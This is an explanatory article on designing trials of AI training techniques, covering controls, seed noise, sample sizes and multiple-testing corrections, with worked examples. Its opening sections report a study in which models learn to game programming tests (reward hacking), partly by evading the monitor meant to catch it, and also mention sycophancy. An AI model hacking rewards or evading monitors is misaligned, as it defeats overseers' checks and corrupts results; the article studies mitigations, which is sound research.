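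If the unprotected models had been the only comparison, any arm with little hacking would have looked successful, including the judge's penalty, which held back learning. Skipping training altogether would have ranked best, since it cuts hacking from 79% to 0.09%. Comparing programming scores as well would not fully solve the problem, because learning to hack also lowers the unprotected models' scores and makes them easy to beat.

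If the trial had used only the loophole-free models as controls, the 15% arm would have looked like a failure, although its hacking rate was less than a fifth of the unprotected rate. A rate of 0% would also have been hard to interpret, because nothing would show that the model would have hacked without the intervention. That can't be assumed, since only 60% of unprotected runs on easier problems learned to hack in a later version of the trial. At that rate, three unprotected runs would all avoid hacking by chance about 6% of the time.

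Wong and colleagues presented a version with two environments at ICLR in 2026, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, and one with three environments at ICML. The November 2026 version, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), used ten seeds per arm and trained for twice as long on the programming problems. It also added, as a placebo, a monitor that is right only half the time, so its penalties carry no information about which answers are hacks. This time most runs with an ordinary probe or judge penalty learned to hack, partly by evading the monitor. The earlier probe may have succeeded because its training data included examples of the same loophole, whereas the new one learned from other tasks.

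One of the added environments rewards the model for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. The model sometimes did this even before training, so zero is not a reasonable target for the rate. Improved versions of the interventions lowered the rate by 22 to 23 percentage points from the unprotected level, which brought it down to that of the loophole-free models.

### AxBench and the plain prompt

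Research on steering used to compare steering methods mainly with one another. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, added prompting and fine-tuning. They tried to make two Gemma models work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions, and repeated this for 500 concepts. A judge model gave each answer 0 to 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any of them is low. These are the averages for some of the methods:

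| Method | How it works | Score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the model's activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns a steering vector from examples | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | Adds the average difference between activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
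| Sparse autoencoder | Adds a direction found by a network that splits activations into many features | 0.165 |

ReFT-r1, the team's own method, was the best of a group of methods that lost to an instruction in the prompt. Without the first three rows, it would naturally look like a large advance, because it scored more than three times as high as sparse autoencoders. The gap between prompting and ReFT-r1 was wider in the larger model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, where prompting scored about 1.07 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 at the better of the two layers tested. Prompting won even though the steering methods could use the best of 14 strengths for each concept.

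Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut these results. They chose and labelled the autoencoder's features using posts that people had already tagged by topic, and picked a separate steering strength for each feature. In several topic areas, steering then scored close to LoRA, though still below prompting. However, they took the LoRA score from the original study, which used different concepts. When they reran prompting on their own concepts, its score rose as well, possibly because the new labels were simpler. LoRA might have improved for the same reason, so the comparison with prompting is more reliable.

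Jørgensen and Hansen also say that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because the model was trained to follow instructions. If the trial is meant to help someone choose a way to control the model, that training is a reason to include prompting. The objection would matter if the trial were instead measuring how well researchers understand the model's internals.

Prompting outperforms steering on some tasks but not others. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an unsteered model, prompting and several steering methods on three models. On Qwen3-8B, the unsteered model met simple format requirements, such as writing in lower case, 3% of the time. The best steering method raised this to 39% and prompting to 96%. On maths problems, the model scored 81.4% without steering, 79.3% with a prompt and 84.3% with the best steering method. However, the best of the five steering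 methods solved only eight more of the 280 problems than the unsteered model, which could easily be chance.

### Random rewards that raise maths scores

In reinforcement learning on maths problems, the model normally earns a reward for each correct answer. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) changed what earned the reward and kept the rest of the training the same. Its main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

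| What earns the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (the reward is a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The model rewarded for correct answers scored 29.1 points higher than the untreated model but only 7.7 points higher than the model given random rewards. Without the random-reward control, researchers would have attributed all 29.1 points to rewarding correct answers. When Shao and colleagues set the reward to zero for every answer, nothing changed, as expected, because their algorithm, GRPO, learns only from differences in reward.

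Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to write Python code while working on a problem, although it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and 61% of those were correct, compared with 28% of the others. Random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. In the paper's 2026 revision, they attribute this increase to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the current probability, so tokens that are already likely can gain more, and random rewards can strengthen existing tendencies instead of cancelling out. Llama and OLMo models, which had no such useful tendency, mostly gained little or got worse.

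The team also tested a simple alternative to training, which was to make the untreated Qwen model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%, about half the gain from training on correct answers. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

The untreated model's score is disputed. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and concluded that most had scored the starting models too low because better prompts, answer formats and settings would have raised the scores. Graphcore's review of the paper, *Spurious Rewards*, summarizes the dispute and puts the correct starting score at about 64.3%. If so, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from rewarding correct answers shrinks from 29.1 to 14.2. The difference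 between those two arms is still 7.7 points, because the baseline error affects both equally.

It is still unclear why random rewards help. The model may have already seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems after reading the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B can complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same Qwen model on newly generated calculations, and only correct rewards led to steady improvement. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found gains from random rewards in Llama models too, and calculated that clipping is too weak to explain them.

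In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found gains on synthetic problems, which the model could not simply have memorised. They trained a partly finished version of OLMo-2 with random rewards and replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, no run got above 23%. The best run exaggerates the typical effect. In a related experiment with 16 runs, the best run gained 43.5 points and the average gain was 13.7 points.

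Trial organisers can measure the gain from a random reward on their own starting model, and how much more a real reward adds, without settling this debate. They have to repeat this for each starting model, because in Shao and colleagues' experiments the same random reward helped Qwen and did little or nothing for OLMo. They also need several runs, and should compare average scores instead of the best ones.

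### Why the control needs more runs

If the control happens to score two points too low, every technique in the trial looks two points better than it is. An unlucky run in one technique's arm affects only that technique. This matters for the surprising result in the December reward-hacking trial, where both perfect-monitor arms beat the loophole-free models at programming. The two arms do not confirm each other independently, because both comparisons use the same three loophole-free runs. If those runs were unlucky, both arms benefited. (Tests that share a control are correlated, which also affects how to correct for testing many techniques.)

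Suppose there are *K* techniques with *n* runs each, the control has *n*₀ runs, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ. The variance of the difference between a technique and the control is then

σ²/*n* + σ²/*n*₀.

One more control run lowers the second term by about σ²/*n*₀², and does so in all *K* comparisons. Lowering the first term in all of them takes one more run for every technique, so *K* runs buy a reduction of about σ²/*n*², or σ²/(*Kn*²) per run. The best split is the one where a run is worth the same in either place: 1/*n*₀² = 1/(*Kn*²), which gives *n*₀ = √*K* × *n*. With 16 techniques, the control should have four times as many runs as each technique. This is how some ways of dividing 100 runs compare:

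| Runs per technique | Control runs | Standard error, technique against control | Standard error, technique against technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.65σ | 0.58σ |
| 5.9 (equal split) | 5.9 | 0.58σ | 0.58σ |
| 5 | 20 | 0.50σ | 0.63σ |
| 4 | 36 | 0.53σ | 0.71σ |

The organisers would need eight runs in each of the 17 arms, or 136 runs instead of 100, to get a standard error of 0.50σ with equal arms. The exact ratio is not critical, since a control arm nine times the size of a technique's arm still gives a lower standard error than an equal one (last row).

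The gym study came fairly close to the square-root rule. Its control group was between four and five times as large as the average programme's group, and with 53 programmes the rule would have made it about seven times as large. The December reward-hacking trial gave every arm three runs. It had ten monitor arms, so under the rule each of the two trained references would have had nine or ten runs.

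The rule assumes that all runs use the same amount of compute and are equally noisy. If a technique's run uses *c* times as much compute as a control run, the best ratio becomes √(*cK*). In the reward-hacking trial, an unmonitored run took about three hours on four graphics processors and a run with a probe took about three and a half hours on five, so *c* is roughly 1.5. With 16 such arms, the control should have nearly five times as many runs as each arm. An untreated model that gets no training needs only repeated answers, not repeated training runs.

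When a trial has several controls, the extra runs should go to the ones used in the most important comparisons. For example, only the steering arms need a placebo for steering.

### Challenging a technique in use or picking the best of a new set

The √*K* rule gives the most precise comparisons with the control, but these are not always the comparisons that matter. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish two kinds of experiment in *Valuing Winners*. In a champion-challenger experiment, an organisation is deciding whether to replace an option it already uses. In a pick-the-best experiment, it has no default and will adopt one of the new options. They give megastudies as an example of pick-the-best experiments.

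A developer with an established safety training method is in the champion-challenger position. The established method has usually been tuned for years, so most challengers will probably not improve on it, and switching has costs and risks. The developer should therefore require strong evidence that a challenger is better by enough to justify switching. The established method is the relevant control and should get the extra runs. If developers would add the new technique to their existing training rather than replace it, the trial should compare the existing training with and without the addition.

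In a pick-the-best trial, the control does not affect which technique comes first, and extra control runs make the choice less reliable because they leave fewer runs for the techniques. In the table above, moving from an equal split to 20 control runs increases the standard error of the difference between two techniques from 0.58σ to 0.63σ. If the organisers have to adopt one of the 16 and the costs are similar, they should divide the runs evenly among the techniques and take the highest scorer, even if its lead is not statistically significant. When two techniques are nearly equal, choosing the worse one does little harm.

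People choosing among techniques need a control if they might adopt none of them, or if they have to know whether the winner's benefit justifies its cost. But they can postpone most of the control runs until they have a winner, and then run the winner and the control again with new seeds.

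## Random variation and how large a trial must be

If the organisers trained a model with the same technique again and scored it on new test items, the score would change. A two-point lead means little when chance alone routinely moves scores by three points, so the organisers need to know how large this variation is before they decide on the size of the trial. They also need to know its sources, because each has a different remedy.

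### Where the noise comes from

| Source of noise | What reduces it | What cancels when two arms share it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | More items | How hard each item is |
| Sampled answers | More answers per item, more items or more runs | Nothing |
| AI judge | More judges, or checks against human ratings | The judge's general strictness |
| Training seed | More runs with new seeds | Nothing |
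| Starting model | More starting models | The model's general level |

 

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports how often models switched between refusing and complying with the same request. The rate was 19.4% at temperature 1.0, where the model picks its words fairly freely, and 7.8% at temperature 0, where it should always pick the most probable word. Scoring a single answer per prompt misclassified 7.6% of prompts. Such errors partly average out over hundreds of prompts, so they affect an arm's score less than they affect the result for any one prompt.

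Asking the same judge again removes little of the judge's error. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the same texts repeatedly, and 94% of the scores were identical. Haiku agreed only moderately with another judge, GPT-4.1-mini, with a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the choice of judge explained about seven times as much of the variation in scores as the strategy for prompting the judge.

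If the same judge scores every arm, its strictness lowers all the scores roughly alike, but a bias towards one arm's style raises that arm's scores on every item and in every run. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging within one design reduces the noise from items, prompt wordings and repeated answers, but the influence of the model and the scoring method shrinks only if researchers average over several models and scoring methods. Adding a second judge takes little extra work, since it can score the saved answers without any new training.

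The starting model is partly a product of chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studied 150 small models, built from 25 pretraining datasets with three pretraining runs on each. Every pretrained model received the same safety training twice, with different seeds. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models gave in to jailbreaks, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, though the uncertainty is wide (12% to 70% for the dataset). A trial that uses a single starting model varies only the safety-training seed, so adding seeds cannot show whether a technique happens to suit that pretraining run.

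### A formula for the error

Suppose an arm has *R* training runs, and each trained model gives one answer to each of *N* items. The variance of the arm's average score is then approximately

*V*(run)/*R* + *V*(item)/*N* + *V*(answer)/(*RN*).

*V*(run) is the variance between training runs, *V*(item) measures how much the arm's chance of success differs between items, and *V*(answer) is the random variation in single answers. The standard error is the square root of the total.

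When every answer either passes or fails and half of them pass, *V*(item) and *V*(answer) add up to 50², or 2,500 squared percentage points. How they divide depends on the items. In the worst case, the arm always passes some items and always fails the others, so all 2,500 belong to the items. With a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, 5 runs and 200 items, the variance is

2²/5 + 2,500/200 = 0.8 + 12.5 = 13.3,

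and the standard error is about 3.65 points. The items contribute 94% of the variance. Quadrupling the runs to 20 would lower the standard error only to 3.56, while quadrupling the items to 800 would lower it to 2.0. At the other extreme, where the arm has an even chance on every item, the standard error is already 1.8 points, because the five runs provide 1,000 independent answers.

The item term belongs in the formula only if the items represent a larger class of situations. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test whose questions are all public, where only the score on those questions matters. Most tests of honesty or refusal are meant to predict behaviour on requests that nobody has written yet, so the formula for those tests should include the term.

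### Scoring every arm on the same items

If two such arms had separate sets of items, the standard error of the difference between them would be √2 × 3.65, or 5.2 points. With the same items, only those on which the arms differ contribute noise. Suppose the arms get different results on 20 of the 200 items, ten in each direction. The difference on an item is then 100 points, −100 points or, usually, zero, with a variance of 1,000. The variance of the overall difference becomes

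2 × 0.8 + 1,000/200 = 6.6,

which gives a standard error of 2.6 points, half of what it was. Pairing also changes what the organisers should buy next. With 2,000 shared items and the same rate of disagreement, the standard error is 1.4 points, and three quarters of the variance comes from the training runs.

Wang, a researcher at Meta, works through a similar case with HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. For two models that solve about half of them, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant if the analysis ignores the pairing and uses one answer per problem. Either pairing or averaging over many answers reduces this to 8 points. Doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

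These figures describe finished models, but a comparison of techniques must also account for variation between training seeds. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their seed. On one question-answering test, more pairs differed significantly than would be expected by chance. If an analysis treats the test items as the only source of noise, two runs of the same technique can therefore appear to differ significantly. One remedy is to resample both the runs and the items many times and measure how much the difference between the arms varies.

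### How much safety scores vary between seeds

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, then sent the models 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion parameters complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. A range of nine points among five runs suggests a standard deviation of about four points. Random variation in the answers alone would give a standard deviation of two points at most, so much of the spread must come from training. Most other combinations varied less. Scores also varied when they tested the same model five times, and varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals.

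More recent measurements also show large differences between seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, and used two seeds for each. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. An effect that is significant with only one of two seeds is weak evidence that the seeds really differ, but the effect sizes differed too. On a ten-point scale, the effect on Llama-3.1-70B was 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other.

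*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used five models with five seeds each. One method raised sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by 4.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 12.0. If the 25 results were independent, the standard error would be 2.4 points. But runs of the same model tend to give similar results, and if all the variation were between models, the standard error would be 5.4 points, larger than the effect.

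Seed noise can also appear as occasional failures. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks building five more training datasets because accuracy would not improve. Then they retrained one configuration with three seeds and got 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This spread was larger than any of the data or training recipe effects they had been trying to explain. This was not a safety test, but the reward-hacking trial showed the same pattern, with some arms failing in one run out of three. If a technique fails a third of the time, three runs will miss the problem 30% of the time and five runs 13% of the time. Trials should therefore publish the score of every run, since an average of 74% could come from three similar models or from two good ones and a failure.

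### When different seeds produce the same model

Repeating a run with a new seed is useful only if the seed affects the training. In Li's comparison of training algorithms, DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds, so its standard deviation was zero. This happened because of a default setting in PyTorch, a software library for training AI models. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which orders the training examples and divides them among processors, uses seed 0 unless the programmer passes it another one, and Li's program didn't. Nothing else in this kind of training was random, so the three runs produced identical models.

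Li fixed the fault and retrained five algorithms with three seeds each. DPO scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%, all below the original figure. SimPO fell from 43.44% to an average of 38.67%. The five algorithms ranked the same as before, but the original scores came from a single ordering of the data, which happened to raise the scores of all five.

The corrected standard deviations ranged from about 0.3 points for IPO to 2.2 for KTO and SimPO. (Li reports 0.22 to 1.78, but divided by the number of runs instead of one less, which understates the variation in such small samples.) The fault may also remain in part of the 20-variant DPO comparison. The paper reports that 12 variants ended with exactly the same training loss in all five runs, which is hard to reconcile with their different reported test scores.

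Organisers can check for this fault in a few minutes. They can print the first few dozen training examples under two seeds to see whether the order differs, then compare the training loss after some steps or a checksum of the final weights. If these match to the last digit, the second run duplicated the first. Training twice with the same seed is also useful, because any difference must come from the hardware or software. Organisers should also state what their seed controls. Li's corrected seed changed the order of the examples, while Kirouane and Petrocheilos's also changed the initial values of the added weights, so the two measurements of seed noise are not directly comparable.

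### More arms or more repeats

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will find a significant difference when there really is one of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between two arms, the number of runs each arm needs is roughly

2 × ((1.96 + *z*) × σ/Δ)²,

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and *z* is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, calculated that 90% power would take about 11 runs per arm for a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 for 3.2 points. Halving the difference quadruples the runs. Their standard deviation comes from only three runs, so the true requirement could be far lower or higher.

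Li's five DPO runs had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. With that much variation, the sample-size formula gives about 80 runs per arm for 80% power to detect a difference of one point, so Li's statement that five runs per arm are enough cannot be right.

With a fixed budget, each added technique leaves fewer runs for the others. The table below divides 100 runs among 5, 20 or 50 techniques, leaving aside the control. It assumes a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds and enough shared items to make item noise negligible. The last two columns show how much better the top-scoring technique truly is, on average, than a typical one, first if the techniques' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and then if they have one of 1 point.

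| Techniques | Runs each | Standard error of a difference | Difference detectable with 80% power | Winner's true lead, effects vary by 2 | Winner's true lead, effects vary by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 1.3 |

Five arms allow the most precise comparisons, but the best of five techniques is usually nothing special. Fifty arms with two runs each can hardly separate any two techniques, yet picking the top scorer gives the best result on average when the techniques differ a lot. When they differ less, noise decides too much of the ranking and 20 arms do better. (The winner's measured lead will be larger than its true one in every row, because the choice favours lucky arms.)

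The calculation assumes that the fiftieth technique is as promising as the first. If the organisers can tell in advance which ideas are weak, adding them only takes runs away from the others. With two runs per technique, the organisers also can't reliably estimate how much each one varies between seeds. They would have to pool the variation across arms, even though Li's results suggest that some algorithms are several times noisier than others. For a trial meant to find a good candidate, 20 arms with five runs each is a sensible compromise. A trial that has to prove one technique better than another should have fewer arms.

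### Dropping weak arms early

The organisers do not have to fix the division in advance. In adaptive allocation, they run the trial in rounds and give later runs mostly to the arms that did well in earlier ones. With 20 arms and 100 runs, the schedule could be:

1. Train every arm twice (40 runs) and keep the best ten.
2. Train those ten twice more (20 runs) and keep the best five.
3. Train those five four more times (20 runs) and keep the best two.
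4. Train the last two ten more times each (20 runs).

Each finalist ends up with 18 runs instead of five, and the standard error of the difference between two finalists falls from 1.3 to 0.7 points. The main risk is that a good technique falls into the lower half in the first round, after only two runs. The chance of this is about 8% for a technique that is truly 2 points better than the middle of the field, and 24% for one that is 1 point better. The rounds also have to run one after another, whereas all 100 runs can proceed at once if they are divided equally among the techniques.

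In *Making megastudies more effective*, Bowen, Green and Simmons (2022) tested two methods of this kind on data from the gym study, the Walmart trial and another trial of vaccination messages. Successive rejects drops the worst remaining arm after each round until one is left. Exploration sampling estimates the probability *p* that each arm is the best and assigns new participants in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). An arm with a 50% chance of being the best gets about 13 times as many participants as one with a 2% chance.

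In their simulations, adaptive allocation increased the chosen treatment's true lead over the average treatment by 11% to 59% compared with equal allocation, with the largest gains in the smallest trials. It also raised the chance of picking the truly best treatment by 10 to 15 percentage points. In their experiment, 1,500 people pressed two keys alternately for up to ten minutes, and only one of the 60 arms paid people by the number of presses. The adaptive method found that arm. By their estimate, equal allocation would have found it only 55% of the time, and would have needed four times as many people to measure its effect as precisely. The experiment suited the adaptive method because one arm was clearly better by design, whereas leading alignment techniques may differ much less in effectiveness.

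Xu, Qian and Gao (2025), in *MUSE*, propose a design that also aims to measure the winner's effect accurately. They describe it for two treatments and a control. A pilot stage, which used a third of the budget in their simulations, estimates the gap between the treatments and the noise in each arm. The design then divides the remaining participants to minimise the expected squared difference between the winner's estimated effect and the effect of the truly better treatment. Finally, it pools the data from both stages, picks the treatment with the higher average, and subtracts an estimate of the bias that comes from picking the higher one.

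In their simulations, equal allocation picked the better treatment most often, but it measured the winner's effect less precisely than MUSE did. This is consistent with Bowen and colleagues' results, because with two treatments the organisers need good data on both to tell which is better, whereas with 60 they can save a great deal by dropping the hopeless ones.

Adaptive allocation makes the final averages harder to interpret. An arm that starts with two unlucky runs drops out, and its low average stays in the results because no further runs can correct it. The arms also have different numbers of runs, so the highest average may come from an arm that had only a few lucky runs. Bowen and colleagues therefore adjusted the noisier averages more strongly before choosing a winner. When Xu and colleagues left out their bias correction, the winner's estimated effect was clearly biased, and the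 bias remained in larger trials.

A simpler solution is to use the early rounds only to choose the finalists and to report only their scores from the last round. In the schedule above, each finalist's published score would then be based on ten runs, and the standard error of the difference between the two would be 0.9 points instead of 0.7. The small loss of precision is worthwhile because anyone could check the comparison with ordinary statistics.

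### What trials cost

Training and testing the models in Li's roughly 240 runs took about 235 hours on H100 graphics processors. At $3 an hour, that is about $705, or $3 per run, but costs varied widely. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model once with DPO took 20 minutes, or about $1, while the 7-billion-parameter model took six hours, or $18. Reinforcement learning was expensive even on the smallest model, where nine runs used 54 processor-hours.

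The December 2025 reward-hacking trial cost $7,909, according to its funding request on Manifund, a site where donors support research projects. Rented processors cost $7,025 and the Claude Haiku judge cost $884. Running 100 of that trial's unmonitored runs, at 12 processor-hours each, would cost about $3,600 at Li's hourly price. Both totals cover only computing, not the researchers' time.

The best balance between runs and test items also depends on how much computing time each takes. Testing one of Li's models took between 5 and 30 minutes. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, that is about as long as training it, so doubling the number of test items can take as much computing time as doubling the number of runs. For the 7-billion-parameter model, one new DPO run takes as much computing time as at least 12 rounds of testing, so the organisers should make sure they have enough items before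 they add more seeds.

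## Testing many differences at once

After the runs finish, the organisers must work out which differences between arms are more than luck. The usual tool is the *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two arms were truly equal. With the common threshold of 5%, one test in 20 of truly equal arms gives a false positive. If a team compares 19 variants of a technique with the original and none of them changes anything, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. If it compares all 20 with one another, nine or ten of the 190 pairs will, on average, look different by chance.

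The 62% figure assumes the tests are independent, but they share a control, so they are not. When every arm has the same number of runs, the chance of at least one false positive among the 19 tests is about 41%. However, false positives tend to come in groups with a shared control.

### Corrections and the questions they suit

Bonferroni's correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 19 tests and a 5% threshold, each *p*-value must be below 0.0026. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive across the tests, at 5% or less.

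Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer differences. The analyst sorts the *p*-values and compares the smallest with 5%/19. If it is below that threshold, the analyst compares the next one with 5%/18, then the next with 5%/17, and so on until one is not below its threshold. That one and all larger ones count as not significant. Holm's procedure takes only a minute longer, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni's.

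Dunnett's test compares several arms with one control. Unlike Bonferroni and Holm, it accounts for the comparisons sharing that control. The analyst divides each difference by its standard error and compares the result with a critical value, set so that if all the arms were equal, there would be only a 5% chance of any result exceeding it. With 20 arms, including the control, and five runs in each, the critical value is about 3.0, compared with 3.1 for Bonferroni and 2.0 without a correction. Tukey's test works similarly but compares all pairs of arms. In their standard forms, both tests assume that every arm is equally noisy.

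The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The analyst again sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, but compares the *k*-th one with a limit of *k* × 5%/19. The largest *p*-value at or below its limit counts as significant, and so do all smaller ones, even if some exceed their own limits. Duckworth and Milkman report using this procedure in the Walmart trial, partly because it allows for the positive correlation that a shared control creates.

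| Question | Suitable method | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Which techniques beat the control? | Dunnett | The chance of any false positive |
| Which techniques differ from one another? | Tukey, or Holm on all pairs | The chance of any false positive |
| Which techniques deserve a second trial? | Benjamini–Hochberg | The expected share of false positives |
| Which techniques could be the best? | A confidence set for the best | The chance of leaving out the true best |

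A false positive does little harm if it only leads to a second trial, so Benjamini–Hochberg makes sense for a first screening. A developer who is about to replace an established safety method should want a stricter guarantee against false positives.

### The 20 variants of DPO

Li's comparison of 20 versions of DPO is a good case for trying these procedures, because the paper publishes the average, standard deviation and *p*-value for every variant. Ordinary DPO solved an average of 49.8% of the 1,319 maths test problems across its five runs on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Eleven variants did better and eight did worse.

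Li compared each variant with DPO using Welch's *t*-test, which allows the two arms to differ in noisiness, and applied Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0026. The five smallest *p*-values are below, with the limits that Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg would set for them:

| Variant | Difference from DPO (points) | Standard deviation between runs | *p* | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit at 5% | Benjamini–Hochberg limit at 10% |
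|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | −11.5 | 2.1 | <0.0001 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 | 0.0053 |
| ORPO | +4.1 | 0.6 | 0.0134 | 0.0028 | 0.0053 | 0.0105 |
| DPOP | +3.9 | 1.8 | 0.0189 | 0.0029 | 0.0079 | 0.0158 |
| AlphaPO | −8.1 | 5.1 | 0.0204 | 0.0031 | 0.0105 | 0.0211 |
| SPPO | +2.8 | 1.5 | 0.0521 | 0.0033 | 0.0132 | 0.0263 |

Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO under Bonferroni's threshold, and it is worse. Holm's procedure and Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% give the same result. But this result depends on the false discovery rate Li accepted. At 10%, AlphaPO's *p*-value of 0.0204 would have been just below its limit of 0.0211. ORPO and DPOP would then have counted as significant improvements, because their *p*-values are smaller than AlphaPO's.

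Under Dunnett's test, AlphaPO now joins SimPO as significantly worse than DPO. The test pools the noise of all 20 arms and requires a difference from DPO of about 4.8 points for significance, which ORPO and DPOP still don't reach. However, AlphaPO's scores varied between runs about twice as much as the average variant's, so pooling makes its result look more certain than it is.

Some arms may also be poor tests of the methods they are named after. SPPO's training loss grew to 84, and CalDPO's ended between 10 and 45, which Li describes as pathological. Both still scored higher than DPO.

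### Whether the loss function matters

Li concludes that no variant significantly outperformed DPO, which is true of these data at the threshold Li chose. Li also concludes that changing the loss function is worth only about one point, far less than the choice between broader types of training, so practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO and the field should invest less in new variants. The second conclusion needs evidence that the variants are nearly equal, which a lack of significant differences doesn't provide.

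With five runs per arm and DPO's standard deviation of 2.3 points, the standard error of a difference is 1.4 points. A variant has to beat DPO by about 4.3 standard errors, or 6 points, to pass the threshold of 0.0026. It would need a true advantage of nearly 8 points to have an 80% chance of passing. A variant with the one-point advantage that Li expected the design to detect has a less than 1% chance of passing.

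The confidence interval for ORPO's advantage over DPO runs from about −2 to +10 points when widened to match Bonferroni's threshold, so the test rules out little. A real advantage is plausible because ORPO's loss function includes an SFT term, and SFT beat DPO by more than five points in Li's main comparison.

DPO was the control in all 19 comparisons but had only five runs. Under the square-root rule for shared controls, it would have had 22. If the variants were as noisy as DPO, the 17 extra runs would have lowered the required difference from 6 points to just under 4.

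A different test, which Li did not run, is whether all the variants could be equal. It uses all the arms together instead of looking for a single one that stands out, so it needs no correction for 19 comparisons. Li's published averages and standard deviations are enough to calculate it. To give Li's conclusion its best chance, the following calculation leaves out SimPO and AlphaPO, the two variants with the worst scores:

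1. The average scores of the remaining 18 arms have a variance of 5.84 squared points.
2. The average variance between runs of the same arm is 5.68. An average of five runs should therefore vary by 5.68/5 = 1.14 from chance alone.
3. The ratio of the two, known as *F*, is 5.84/1.14 = 5.1. If all 18 arms were equal, it would usually be close to 1, and a ratio of 5.1 or more would occur less than once in 10,000 trials.

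Welch's version of the test, which allows the arms to differ in noisiness, also rejects equality (*p* < 0.001). Subtracting the expected noise from the observed variance leaves 4.7, so the true scores of these 18 arms appear to have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The test still rejects equality when we keep only DPO and the 11 variants that scored above it (*p* ≈ 0.01), although Li writes that "the upside is noise, the downside is real".

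These figures come from rounded summaries rather than the raw scores, and there is some doubt about the raw scores too. If the seed fault also affected the 12 variants with identical training losses, each variant's five runs were copies and provide much less information than the calculation assumes. In the extreme case where every arm's five runs provided only as much information as one, we would expect chance alone to produce a variance of 5.68, close to the observed 5.84, and the evidence against equality would disappear.

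Li's runs with the repaired seed are somewhat reassuring. Four of the algorithms appear in both sets of runs, and their averages differ by less than 0.7 points between the two. In the repaired runs, IPO beat DPO by 3.2 points, and its worst run was 2.4 points above DPO's best. With three runs each, the *p*-value is about 0.01. DPO, IPO and KTO were only 1.2 points apart before the repair, close to Li's estimate of one point for the effect of the loss function, but 3.2 points apart afterwards.

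So the loss function probably matters by a few points for this model and this test. The test of equality does not identify which arms differ, so it doesn't prove that ORPO or any other particular variant beats DPO. Part of the spread may also come from the untuned default settings rather than the loss functions. Finding out would require training DPO, ORPO, DPOP and IPO again with perhaps 20 working seeds each and the same amount of tuning.

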